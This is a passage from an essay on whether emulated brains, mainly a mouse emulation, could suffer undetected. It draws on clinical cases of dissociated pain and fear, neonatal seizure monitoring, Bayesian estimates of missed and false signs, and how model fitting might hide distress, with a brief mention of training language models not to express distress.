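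Researchers have practical reasons for concentrating on vision. They can show a mouse the same video clip many times and average its responses, but they can't repeatedly frighten it in the same way, because the mouse learns what to expect. Recording sessions also tend to last about an hour, which is long enough to study how neurons respond to videos but too short to follow a mood that develops over days.

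### Patients who can think normally but feel differently

Brain injuries can change pain or emotion while leaving perception and thought largely intact. In 1928 the psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull all over her body, yet barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes their observation that she never tried to avoid the investigator. Schilder and Stengel named the condition pain asymbolia, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases.

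In *Asymbolia for pain*, Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) described six more patients, five of whom had had strokes. They did not withdraw from painful stimuli, showed little or no appropriate emotion and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. They ignored threatening gestures too, and five of them ignored spoken threats. All six had damage to the insula.

Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. Klein and Duval (2023) contrast two explanations in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* Nikola Grahek thought that pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that the injury removes the second. Klein argues that the patients no longer care about their bodies in general, which would explain why some also ignore loud noises and oncoming trucks. *Pain asymbolia is not pain* challenges the assumption that they feel pain. An emulation with a similar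 fault might detect every pinch accurately and not mind any of them, so testing whether it could locate and grade harmful stimuli would not reveal the fault. The opposite pattern may exist too. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999) describes a 57-year-old man who, after a stroke, seemed to have the unpleasantness without the sensation, although he may just have been unable to say where the pain was.

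Another patient's case makes it hard to say where the unpleasantness of pain arises. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) tested a man they call Roger. A brain infection at 28 had destroyed 90 percent of his insula, all of his amygdala and nearly all of his anterior cingulate cortex, another region that brain scans link to the unpleasantness of pain. He has severe amnesia, but his intelligence, language and attention are normal. They put his hand in water at 0°C four times, on separate days. He rated the pain at the maximum in three of the four trials, cried out, and withdrew his hand after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. The healthy men were much younger on average, so the comparison is rough, but Roger was clearly in pain.

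Several tests of the emulated mouse assumed that pain becomes unpleasant in the insula, and Roger's case weakens that assumption. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that his brainstem and thalamus, which are largely intact, could play a critical role in his pain, and that his brain may have reorganized since the infection. They also point out that nobody has replicated Berthier and colleagues' finding. So a mouse emulation with a faulty or missing insula might still suffer.

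Brain damage can also impair fear while sparing thought, and impair one kind of fear while sparing another. A rare disease destroyed the amygdala of a patient known as S.M. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that she showed no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films, or when she was held up at knifepoint. Feinstein and his colleagues asked her and two other women with amygdala damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide. All three panicked, tried to pull off their masks and said afterwards that the feeling was completely new to them. Only 3 of 12 healthy people panicked. If the damage had made no difference, the chance that all three patients would be among the six who panicked would be about 4 percent. Many of the healthy people began to sweat before they inhaled, but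 the patients showed no fear until the gas reached them.

Two patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes kept their intelligence but changed in other ways. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Phineas Gage's movement, speech, memory and intelligence were unimpaired after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, but he no longer seemed to care about other people's feelings. A man known as EVR, a community leader before surgeons removed a brain tumor, lost his respect for social conventions. *Economic and social values in the brain* adds that he could take hours to decide where to eat. An emulated person with the same fault might do well on most tests of memory and reasoning. These cases are weaker evidence about pain, since the damage mainly affected concern for others and the ability to make decisions.

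These cases show that the researcher was right to consider an emulation that thinks accurately but feels wrongly. They don't show whether 30 percent was a reasonable estimate. Doctors write about patients like S.M. because they are unusual, and most brain injuries damage several abilities together. An injury also removes particular regions from a brain that developed normally and then has years to adapt, whereas missing peptides would affect every region of an emulation at once. The emulation would not adapt unless its modelers had included the processes by which brains adapt. Most of the evidence also comes from patients' reports of their feelings, and some people with asymbolia had trouble with language.

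### Too little distress or too much

An emulation's errors, including missing parts, could increase its distress as well as reduce it. Roger felt at least as much pain as healthy men, and the women with amygdala damage panicked more often than healthy people did. The researchers in both cases suggest that the lost regions normally restrain the response.

| What the emulation gets wrong | How distress could be too low | How distress could be too high |
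|---|---|---|
| Neuropeptides | Peptides that help to transmit pain are missing | The brain's own opioids, which relieve pain, are missing |
| Signals from the blood | The mouse can never feel short of breath | Neurons that sense carbon dioxide receive a constant signal of suffocation |
| Slow changes of state | Fear stops as soon as the threat is gone | Fear never subsides |
| The amygdala | The mouse does not fear predators | Panic starts more easily |

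The suffocation signal could arise by accident. If the modelers leave out the blood, they must still give some input to the neurons that sense it, because those neurons are in the connectome. A default value that looks harmless might match the input those neurons would receive in a living mouse only when it could not breathe. Such an error might explain the emulated mouse that cowers in its quiet cage, and a maze test would reveal it only if the fear was strong enough to disrupt learning.

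### Testing the affective circuits directly

Since researchers can learn little about these errors from success in a maze, they would need to compare the emulation with living mice on fear and pain. Roger's case suggests that they should record from the brainstem and thalamus as well as the amygdala and insula, and leave some of those recordings out when fitting the emulation.

Breathing carbon dioxide would be a good test, because the modelers could supply the gas through the simulated blood without altering the affective circuits. According to *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2*, people report anxiety at low concentrations and fear and panic at higher ones, and rats' defensive behavior seems consistent with the same feelings. An accurate emulation should shift from mild to strong signs at about the same concentrations as living mice. Sensitivity varies a lot between individuals,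 so, as with morphine, the best comparison would be the original mouse's response.

Silencing the amygdala would make the test more specific. John Wemmie, the senior researcher on the S.M. experiment, had shown in mice that the amygdala can detect carbon dioxide and produce fear, so he was surprised that the women panicked without an amygdala. With the amygdala silenced, an emulated mouse should therefore probably fear the gas less, whereas an emulated person should still panic. This difference, like the failure of the NK1 blockers in people, would be hard to reproduce by accident.

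The researchers should also test fear of outside threats. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists tasks on which people with amygdala damage do badly, including learning that a signal predicts something unpleasant and startling more strongly under threat. Both tasks work in mice. They could not replace the carbon dioxide test, because *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* suggests that people can feel the effects of the gas, and respond to it physically, without the defensive reactions that the amygdala coordinates. An emulation could therefore startle normally and still panic whenever its simulated blood chemistry changed.

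Another test would check the path from the body to the brain. *Can Interoception Improve the Pragmatic Search for Biomarkers in Psychiatry?* describes isoproterenol, a drug that acts mainly on the heart and blood vessels. Researchers could make an emulation's simulated heart respond to the drug as a living heart does, then see whether activity in the emulated brain changes as it does in a living mouse.

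Researchers could find out how much the missing chemistry matters by building two versions of the same emulation, one with a map of peptides and receptors like the worm's and one without. If both versions predicted the visual cortex equally well but only the version with peptides predicted the amygdala of a frightened mouse, the researchers would know that an emulation's accuracy in vision is little evidence of its accuracy in fear. Zanichelli and colleagues describe expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses and keeps molecular labels in place. The method might eventually show the wiring and the receptors in the same brain.

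## Missed distress and false alarms

Even if the emulated mouse's affective circuits are accurate, observers see only the emulation's output. A missing connection between those circuits and the output could hide real distress, and noise or a stray reflex could move the face when the mouse feels nothing.

Doctors who care for newborns sometimes miss seizures and sometimes diagnose them when there are none. They can count these errors because an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, shows many seizures whether or not the baby moves.

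### Seizures in newborns

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Frequency of Clinical Seizures in Paroxysmal Events in a Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, recorded video and EEG from 64 newborns while nurses and doctors noted every episode they took for a seizure. The staff noted 309 episodes, and the EEG confirmed 63 (20 percent). Sudden jerks coincided with a seizure on the EEG nine times out of ten, but small movements such as blinking or mouthing did so only 11 times out of 64, and changes in vital signs once in 128. Fifty-two of the babies had received anti-seizure drugs because of what staff saw, and the recordings led doctors to stop the drugs in 25.

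These babies had all shown suspicious signs, so the study could not count seizures that nobody suspected. An earlier study that Chan and colleagues cite, by Murray and colleagues (2008), could count them because it monitored 51 newborns at risk of seizures for up to three days. The EEG recorded 526 seizures in nine of them. Only 179 of these seizures (34 percent) had signs visible on video, and the staff recognized and recorded 48 (9 percent). The staff also recorded 129 suspected seizures when the EEG showed none.

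The EEG is an imperfect standard. *Questions and Controversies in Neonatal Seizures* points out that doctors define a seizure on the EEG by repetitive, evolving waves, which doesn't fit some types, such as spasms, so a few of the false alarms may have been real seizures. A seizure is also not the same as distress. But the babies show how much an observer can miss even when the brain has a complete body. Someone watching an emulated mouse could read every simulated neuron, which an EEG can't do, but she would have no agreed definition of distress to look for in the readings.

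### How distress can go unseen

The simplest fault is in the motor output. *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* notes that surgeons who operated on infants without adequate pain relief in the 1980s routinely gave them drugs that block signals from nerves to muscles. A baby on such a drug cannot grimace or pull away, however much the operation hurts. A tracing error that disconnected the emulated mouse's facial motor neurons from its face would likewise prevent it from grimacing, even if it were in pain.

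Sometimes a distress signal in an emulated brain cannot show in the simulated body. The body may have no muscles around the eyes, or the neurons that would move those muscles may not be connected to it, as with the escape neurons of Eon's fly.

Software that translates brain activity into movement can also miss distress if its builders trained it only on mice that were walking, eating and grooming, because it would never have learned to produce a grimace. If the emulated mouse were terrified, the software might translate its brain activity into the closest movement in its training data, and an observer would see a pause in grooming.

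The software may also update too slowly for a brief burst of firing to move the face. Suppose the face moves only when its motor neurons fire more than 100 times a second, and a pinch makes them fire five times in 10 milliseconds, a rate of 500 a second. If the brain and body exchange information every 100 milliseconds, and the software averages the firing over each interval, the rate comes out at 50 a second and the face stays still.

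Finally, the activity may never reach the software. *Clinical thresholds in pain-related facial activity linked to differences in cortical network activation in neonates* explains that signals from a painful stimulus travel up a baby's spinal cord together and separate at the brainstem. One path leads to the facial nerves and the other through the thalamus to the cortex. An emulation could have an error in the first path but not the second.

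Healthy babies' facial expressions don't always match their brain responses either. Slater, Cantarella and colleagues (2008) compared the two in *How Well Do Clinical Pain Assessment Tools Reflect Pain in Infants?* According to Medical Xpress (2008), the babies' faces did not change on 13 of 33 test occasions, but their brains responded on 10 of those 13. The study was small and took place at one center.

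Research on sugar shows how hard it is to interpret a disagreement between measures. Hospitals often give babies a sucrose solution before a needle. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* cites a review of 74 studies, with more than 7,000 infants, which suggests that sucrose works for short procedures. But in a blinded randomized trial, sucrose changed neither the brain's response to a heel prick nor the reflex that pulls the leg away. The babies' faces did become calmer, according to Gursul, Hartley and Slater (2019) in *Nociception and the neonatal brain*. Other studies have found that sugar weakens the brain's response, but Gursul and colleagues think the trial used a measure more specific to harmful stimuli.

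They suggest that sucrose may reduce the behavior that goes with distress without changing how the harmful stimulus is processed. If sucrose also reduces the distress, the calm faces were accurate and the brain response was misleading. If it does not, sucrose has been hiding pain from the people trying to relieve it. Which reading is correct depends on whether the brain response tracks distress or only nociception.

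Treatment can remove a sign without removing its cause. Chan and colleagues note that anti-seizure drugs often reduce visible seizures while electrical seizures continue or even increase. Similarly, a simulated painkiller could stop an emulated mouse's grimace without removing its cause, and so could fitting the model to recordings.

### How a sign can appear without distress

Many spiking neuron models need random input to behave at all like a living brain. A living neuron constantly receives signals from its neighbors and from distant regions, even when nothing is happening to the animal. A model usually lacks some of those sources, and without them its neurons may never come near their firing threshold, as in Shiu and colleagues' fly model. Modelers often compensate by sending each neuron spikes at random times.

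In the fly model, a resting neuron sits 7 millivolts below its threshold, and about 160 synapses have to be active at once to make it fire. If random input held it only 2 millivolts below, about 46 synapses would be enough, and inhibition would have some activity to suppress. But a neuron that close to firing will sometimes fire because a few random spikes arrive together. When this happens in the circuits that control the face, the emulated mouse may grimace for no reason.

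The chance of a false alarm grows with the time spent watching. If random input produces a grimace in 1 percent of minutes, an observer has about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one in five minutes and about a 40 percent chance in fifty minutes.

Excitation can also amplify itself. In a loop of neurons where each spike causes 0.9 further spikes on average, a burst of 100 spikes dwindles to about 35 after ten rounds. If every synapse were 30 percent stronger, each spike would cause 1.17 further spikes, and the burst would grow to about 480. An emulation with slightly too little inhibition could therefore have something like a seizure, which might clench the facial muscles into a pained expression. An observer could not safely dismiss that expression as a false alarm, because although people usually lose consciousness in a seizure that involves the whole brain, they can stay aware in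 one that involves only part of it.

In other cases the sign comes from a reflex circuit that works correctly when little else in the emulation does. Researchers often study pain by injecting an animal's paw with formalin, an irritant, and watching it lick, lift and flinch the paw. *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test* (1992), a McGill University thesis, describes cutting through the nervous system at successive levels to find which parts this behavior needs. The full behavior needed nothing above the brainstem. An emulation that was wrong everywhere above the brainstem might therefore still lick its paw as a real animal would.

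In *The affective component of pain in rodents*, Johansen, Fields and Manning recorded how rats licked and flinched in response to formalin, and separately measured whether the rats later avoided the place where they had felt it. They took the avoidance to reflect how unpleasant the pain was. If an emulated mouse licked its paw but went straight back to the place where it had received simulated formalin, the licking would probably be a false alarm, although the mouse might just have a bad memory.

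### Crying without sadness

People can say whether their expressions match their feelings. *Pseudobulbar Affect* (De Faria Sousa and Espinosa, 2025) reviews a condition in which patients with brain damage or disease have sudden bouts of laughing or crying out of proportion to their mood. The episodes last seconds to minutes and stop abruptly, and the patients are not persistently sad in between. On the classic explanation, a brainstem center coordinates the muscles of the face, breathing and voice, and higher brain regions normally restrain it. When disease interrupts that control, the center can set off crying by itself.

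Such symptoms are common, though nobody has a precise figure. In *PRISM*, Brooks, Crumpacker and colleagues (2013) gave a questionnaire to 5,290 American patients with one of six neurological conditions. Of these, 37 percent scored above the usual cutoff and 9 percent above a stricter one. One of the study's five authors worked for a drug company. The questionnaire also gives false alarms. In an earlier group of patients with multiple sclerosis, 45 percent of those whom physicians judged not to have the condition scored above the usual cutoff. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor neurons, *Definitions, phenomenology, diagnosis, and management of the disorders of laughter and crying* combines 15 studies and gives a prevalence of 27 percent, but the estimates range from 11 to 71 percent.

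The mismatch between crying and feeling is often only partial. *Pathological laughter and crying* (2001) describes episodes that have no apparent trigger, or that follow something that would not have made the patient laugh or cry before. But when Finegan, Kleinerova and colleagues questioned 14 patients with a related motor neuron disease for *Pseudobulbar affect* (2025), 13 said that their episodes were exaggerated reactions to a relevant trigger. None had episodes without any trigger, and only one described a heightened emotional state. For these patients, the crying was mostly a false alarm about how much they felt. An emulated mouse with a similar fault might grimace as if in agony at a mild discomfort, and an observer who judged severity by the strength of the grimace would greatly overestimate the discomfort.

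This condition also exposes a weakness in drug tests. De Faria Sousa and Espinosa report that antidepressants can reduce the episodes, apparently by restoring control over expression rather than by improving mood. Suppose an emulated person cried often and stopped after a tester gave her a simulated antidepressant. The tester might conclude that sadness had caused the crying, but the drug would have stopped it even if she had not been sad.

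### Rage without a cortex

Animals cannot report a mismatch, so similar cases in animals are harder to interpret. In 1928 Philip Bard showed that cats without a cortex flew into rages. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, researchers called this "sham rage" because it lacked some features of normal rage. Harmless stimuli set it off, it subsided as soon as the stimulus stopped, and the cats directed it at nothing in particular and even bit themselves. When Bard cut lower in the brain and disconnected the posterior hypothalamus, a region deep below the cortex, the cats no longer showed coordinated rage.

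An observer could look for the same features in an emulation. If an emulated mouse's apparent fear ended the instant a shadow passed, and the mouse ran toward the shadow as often as away from it, the observer would have some reason to doubt that it was afraid.

But the word "sham" assumes that a cat needs its cortex to be angry. *Affect before diagnosis* argues that feeling arises below the cortex, which only modulates it. The paper describes a class exercise in which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had sixteen graduate students each watch a pair of rats and say which one had lost its cortex at three days old. Twelve chose wrongly, mostly because the rat without a cortex seemed more engaged. The exercise shows how little behavior depends on the cortex, but not that such a rat feels anything. Roger's case is better evidence for the paper's view. He lost most of the cortical regions that scans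 link to the unpleasantness of pain and still found ice water agonizing, but much of the rest of his cortex survived, which weakens the evidence. If the view is right, Bard's cats may have been truly furious, and a rage display from an emulation with a faulty cortex could be a correct alarm.

### What silence and a sign are worth

The two kinds of error fit into one calculation. Suppose that someone is deciding whether an emulated mouse is in distress by watching for a grimace. Let

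- *p* be the probability of distress before she looks,
- *s* the indicator's sensitivity in intact animals, meaning how often a living mouse in distress shows the sign,
- *w* the chance that the emulation's output channel works,
- *q* the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the sign appears without distress.

A distressed emulation shows the sign only if the channel works and a living mouse would have shown it, so the chance is *s* × *w*. By Bayes' rule,

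P(distress given no sign) = *p*(1 − *sw*) / [*p*(1 − *sw*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

P(distress given a sign) = *psw* / [*psw* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

Suppose *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.05. If the channel certainly works, silence lowers the probability of distress from 30 percent to about 8 percent, because 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.665) is 0.083. If the channel has only a one-in-four chance of working, silence lowers the probability of distress to about 27 percent, so the observer learns almost nothing.

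False alarms matter most when the sign appears. With a working channel and a false-alarm rate of *q* = 0.05, the rate for five minutes of watching, a grimace raises the probability of distress to about 87 percent. With *q* = 0.4, the rate for fifty minutes, a grimace raises it to only 46 percent. A grimace is therefore weaker evidence of distress when the observer has waited longer for it.

| Channel works (*w*) | False-alarm rate (*q*) | Distress after silence | Distress after a sign |
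|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 8% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 27% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 13% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 25% | 44% |

All the inputs to the formulas are invented. The formulas also assume that random input never makes a distressed emulation grimace. If random input caused grimaces as often in distressed emulations as in those without distress, most figures in the table would change by five percentage points or less, but the last would rise from 44 to 51 percent.

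### Why behavior does not reveal the error rates

An observer who runs the emulation many times can count how often the sign appears. That frequency is

*psw* + (1 − *p*)*q*

This single number depends on four unknowns. In both the first and last rows of the table, a sign appears in just over 27 percent of runs. An observer who sees a grimace should be fairly sure of distress in the first row but close to undecided in the last. She could watch for a year without finding out which of the two emulations she had. An emulation that was never in distress but had a false-alarm rate of 27 percent would look the same.

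To estimate *w* and *q* she has to interfere with the emulation. She can check the output channel by stimulating the facial motor neurons and seeing whether the face moves. She should make them fire as they do in living mice, since a much stronger signal might get through a connection that would normally fail. If software translates activity into movement, she can also feed it recordings from living mice in pain and see whether it produces a grimace.

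Suppose the channel has five links, each with a 90 percent chance of working: affective circuits to brainstem, brainstem to facial motor neurons, motor neurons to software, software to simulated muscles, and simulated muscles to visible face. The chance that all five work, *w*, is 59 percent. If stimulating the motor neurons moves the face normally, the last three links work, and *w* rises to 81 percent. With the other numbers as before, silence would leave a 14 percent probability of distress, compared with 19 percent without the check.

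The first two links are harder to check. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, the psychiatrist Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus of cats with an electric current and produced displays of emotion that stopped when the current did. Cats stimulated while drinking milk showed the displays but kept drinking. He concluded that the reactions had no more emotional value than the twitch of a muscle under a current. A similar experiment on an emulated mouse could show that the path from the hypothalamus to the face works, but not that distress activates it. Stimulating the circuits thought to produce distress might cause the mouse to suffer.

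Shuffling the wiring helps to estimate *q*. The researcher keeps the body, the software and the random input, scrambles the brain's connections and pinches the mouse again. If the scrambled emulation grimaces in 30 runs out of 100, much of the grimacing comes from something other than the mouse's wiring. But scrambling also destroys the reflex circuits, so this control misses the false alarms they produce. To find those, she could leave the brainstem and spinal cord intact and disconnect everything above them, as in the formalin experiments. If the mouse still grimaced, the lower circuits could produce the grimace alone. Researchers who think that feeling begins in the brainstem would not count that grimace as a false alarm.

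The third check is to run the emulation with its random input and no pinch. Each run should last as long as a real test, because *q* depends on the time spent watching. If the false-alarm rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing no grimace in 60 such runs would be just under 5 percent, so 60 runs without a grimace would be fair evidence that the rate is lower. She could then repeat the runs with stronger and weaker random input. Stronger input may reactivate a silent pathway to the face, which would raise *w*, but it will probably also raise *q*.

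Noise-only runs measure false alarms only if the emulation is not in distress during them. The emulated mouse that cowers in its quiet cage would cower in these runs too. A researcher who counted every such run as a false alarm would estimate a high *q* and discount the cowering from then on. If the mouse was in fact afraid, she would have counted real signs of fear as false alarms, and her estimate of *q* would be too high.

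## Whether fitting an emulation to data can hide its distress

A tracing error could disconnect an emulated mouse's distress from its facial expressions, and fitting could do so more systematically. Modelers fit an emulation by adjusting it until its output resembles recordings of living animals. If the animals in the recordings show no distress, the adjustment will tend to remove signs of distress from the emulation. Whether it also removes the distress itself depends on which connections it changes.

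### How modelers fit and select

Fitting starts with a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the model's output matches the data. The simplest kind squares the difference between each prediction and the measurement. If a neuron fired 10 times a second in the mouse and fires 14 times a second in the model, the loss is 16. An optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters, calculates whether raising or lowering each one would reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats the process. For the fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues, the loss was the error in estimating motion in clips from a computer-animated film, and training took about 250,000 repetitions.

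In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex using a loss with several terms. Some terms compare the model's firing with recordings from living mice, including how often neurons fire, which directions of movement they respond to most strongly and how closely they fire together. Others keep voltages and synapse strengths realistic. Ito and colleagues warn that if the loss covers only one of these statistics, the optimizer can match it in implausible ways, such as making too many neurons fire together.

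Modelers also select among the models they have fitted. Lappalainen and colleagues ranked their 50 trained versions by error, and Ito and colleagues kept only the single-neuron models that explained at least 70 percent of the variation in a test recording. Neither project was about distress, but people modeling a whole mouse would probably use similar methods.

### How a sign could disappear

Researchers often fit models to animals that are resting or looking at something harmless. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports that the developers of BrainTrace, a training method, applied it to a model of the fly's brain at rest. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex that agreed with scans of people at rest only after its builders greatly strengthened the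 connections between regions. Data from a resting brain can justify such a change, but they don't show how it would affect the brain's response to pain.

Recordings from restrained or anesthetized animals could do more harm. Researchers often hold a mouse's head still under a microscope, which stresses a mouse that is not used to it. Its heart races and its stress hormones rise, but it cannot run away. Fitting an emulation to that session may build in a link between a stressed brain and a still body. An anesthetized mouse may not respond to a pinch. Unless the model includes the anesthetic, the optimizer has to weaken connections to reproduce the missing response, and they will still be weak when the emulation is supposed to be awake.

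Modelers also add penalties to the loss to keep firing stable. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) gives a common form:

penalty = (*c* / 2) × the sum, over all neurons, of (*f* − *f*\*)²

Here *f* is a neuron's firing rate, *f*\* is a target rate, and *c* sets the penalty's weight. If the target is 10 spikes a second, a neuron firing 12 times a second adds 4 to the sum, and one firing 60 times adds 2,500. The optimizer therefore weakens the inputs to the busiest neurons most. *Bullet Trains* (2026) describes a penalty that lowers the peak voltage of overactive neurons. If panic made some of an emulated mouse's neurons fire 60 times a second during training, such penalties would quiet them, whether those neurons were part of the fear itself or only moved the face. But the penalty that Lappalainen and colleagues used counts too little activity a hundred times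 as heavily as too much, so it mainly keeps neurons from falling silent.

The modelers might also reject emulations that thrash, freeze or have seizures. Ito and colleagues say that training often pushes networks like theirs into runaway excitation or near-complete silence, although their own stayed stable. A modeler would reasonably call either a failed fit. But suppose a laboratory builds 100 mouse emulations, of which 40 are in distress and thrash, 20 are in distress and lie quietly, and 40 are quiet and not in distress. If it discards the thrashing ones, the share in distress falls from 60 to 33 percent. That is an improvement, and it ends whatever the thrashing emulations were going through. But the 20 still in distress all lie quietly, so an inspector who saw only the survivors would see no sign of distress.

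Finally, modelers might train the emulation to move like an ordinary mouse. In the fly with a worm's brain, training changed only the decoder, the software between brain and body. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their decoder and brain model together. If modelers did the same with a mouse, each departure from normal movement would lead the optimizer to change connections in the emulated brain as well as the decoder.

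### A state and its sign

A toy model shows how fitting can remove the sign and leave the state. Let *u* be the strength of a pinch, *a* how strongly the pinch produces an unpleasant internal state, and *b* how strongly that state moves the face. Then

state = *au*

sign = *abu*

Suppose the modelers fit the emulation to sessions in which someone pinched the mouse but a restraint kept its face still. The recorded sign is zero, so the loss is (*abu*)². Setting either *a* or *b* to 0 brings the loss to zero. If *a* is 0, the emulation feels no distress, but if only *b* is 0, it is in distress and doesn't show it. The loss gives no reason to prefer either setting.

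The solution the optimizer reaches depends on where it starts. If it takes small steps in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest, *a*² − *b*² stays constant, and the smaller of the two numbers ends at zero. Starting from *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, it ends with *b* = 0 and *a* ≈ 0.87, so the sign disappears but 87 percent of the distress remains. Starting from *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, it removes the distress. The starting values would come largely from the connectome. If a mouse had more synapses leading into its affective circuits than from them to its face, this kind of fitting would tend to hide the emulation's distress.

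Ito and colleagues used a different optimizer, which changes each strength by a proportion of its current value, so no strength can reach zero. But if it shrank both *a* and *b* to a tenth, the state would fall to 10 percent of its former intensity and the sign to 1 percent. Fitting to data from undisturbed mice would not shrink *a* or *b*, because without a pinch the loss is zero whatever their values.

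Hidden distress becomes more likely if the state does something useful. Suppose it also causes the mouse to learn to avoid the place where it was pinched, and the modelers fit the emulation to that learning as well. Setting *a* to zero would then spoil the match, so the optimizer can reach a perfect score only by setting *b* to zero.

More data could distinguish the two errors. The table shows what each version predicts if *a* and *b* are both 1 in the living mouse and researchers pinch with a strength of 10.

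| Measurement | Living mouse | No distress (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) | Hidden distress (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face of an awake, unrestrained animal after the pinch | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity of the neurons that carry the state | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Face when researchers drive those neurons directly, at a strength of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Filming a free mouse would expose both errors, but it would not determine the values of *a* and *b*. An emulation with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5 would have the right expression but twice the distress. To determine both values, researchers also need one of the other measurements. These require knowing which neurons carry the state, which is hard to establish in a mouse, though easy in a model with one line of algebra.

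Fitting real models shows the same weakness. *Efficient optimization of ODE neuron models using gradient descent* (2024) reports tests on a simulated neuron whose true properties were known. With recordings from every site, fitting reduced the loss by 99.98 percent and left an error of 0.32 in the strength of the sodium channels. With recordings from one site, it reduced the loss by 99.84 percent, but the error was 4.82, about fifteen times as large. The loss alone would have made the two fits look almost equally good.

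Experiments that interfere with neurons can make up for some missing recordings. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* describes a model of how male flies court, trained on the behavior of flies that included some with particular types of visual neuron silenced. The training took account of which type was silenced. Although the model was given no recordings of neurons, its units largely matched the responses of five types of real neuron to test images. For the emulated mouse, the equivalent would be to silence the neurons thought to carry distress in living mice and fit the emulation to the resulting changes.

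### Emma

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, by the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, describes an imaginary emulation, Emma, whose case shows how a company could end up hiding distress. Emma begins as an average of thousands of people's brain scans and thinks incoherently. OpenMind, the company that owns her, adjusts her parameters by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years until she can think clearly. After that, whenever staff notice a pattern of thought or behavior they consider a problem, software changes her parameters to remove it and keep the features they want. They also put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold, and adjust her again if they don't.

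Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind's incentive concerns only the appearance of suffering. Buyers and regulators would react to what they could see. Suppose Emma sobs while doing a customer's accounts, and the staff mark the sobbing as a problem. The software could stop the sobbing by removing her sadness, but Bradley and Saad expect that disabling Emma's pain center would impair her ability to function. If removing her sadness would also impair useful abilities, software that preserves those abilities will tend to keep the sadness and remove only the sobbing, even if nobody at the company intends this.

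Emma's story shows how this could happen, but it isn't evidence that any laboratory has done it. Some laboratories might have the opposite motive. One that used an emulated mouse to study painkillers would want the signs of pain to be as clear as possible. The danger is greater where signs of distress are a nuisance, as they would be for a company that sold emulated workers or a team studying vision whose mouse kept cowering.

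Bradley and Saad also apply their argument to the near-term successors of today's AI systems. Penalizing a language model for expressing distress should make it do so less often, but the toy model suggests that training need not change any state behind those expressions. The parallel is loose because a language model is not a copy of a particular brain. With an emulated mouse, researchers can check whether the state and its sign occur together in the original mouse.

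### When a measure becomes a target

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, describe a similar problem with living animals. They borrow the term "proxy failure" from other researchers. It means that when people are rewarded for their results on a measure, the measure becomes a less reliable guide to the goal it stood for. Animal welfare science began in the late 1970s, when many scientists thought it unscientific to discuss animals' feelings, so its founders chose measures that looked objective, such as heart rate and stress hormones. Scientists, companies and policymakers then worked to lower the stress readings, and many studies recommended changes to animals' conditions on that basis without much discussion of what the readings meant. Browning and Veit think this is partly why the field overlooked animals' pleasures for so long.

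In an emulation, the loss is the measure, and the optimizer lowers it. A farm can improve its stress readings only by changing a few things, such as space or handling, and some of those changes help the animals. An optimizer can change millions of connections, and many combinations would improve the reading without helping the emulated mouse.

Browning and Veit recommend using a few measures that reflect different aspects of welfare, each with a direct causal link to it. Several measures would not be enough for an emulation if modelers fitted them all, because the grimace, heartbeat and squeaks would then all look normal. As in calibration by rounds, researchers should set aside at least one sign, and here they should use it neither in the loss nor in selecting runs. Laboratories should also keep records of the runs they reject, so that someone else can count how many included thrashing.

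### Reasons to expect less hiding

Fitting may remove the distress along with the sign more often than the toy model suggests, because a living mouse shows pain in many ways. Suppose the same state drives several signs in the loss, with strengths *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. The quantity that stays constant during fitting is now *a*² − (*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …). With *a* = 1 and one sign of strength 0.5, the state survived. With five signs of strength 0.5, the squares add up to 1.25, which is more than 1, so the optimizer removes the state and leaves the strengths *b* reduced but above zero. It changes *a* faster because *a* contributes to all five errors. This happens only if the modelers recorded all five signs. If they recorded only the face, the state survives as before.

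Fitting can also remove distress caused by errors in the emulation. The emulated mouse that cowers in its quiet cage may have fear circuits that are too active. If recordings from the living mouse's amygdala in the same cage showed little activity, fitting the emulation to them would reduce the excess activity, and the cowering should then stop because its cause was gone. If researchers decided not to fit the emulation because they were worried about hiding its distress, that distress would continue.

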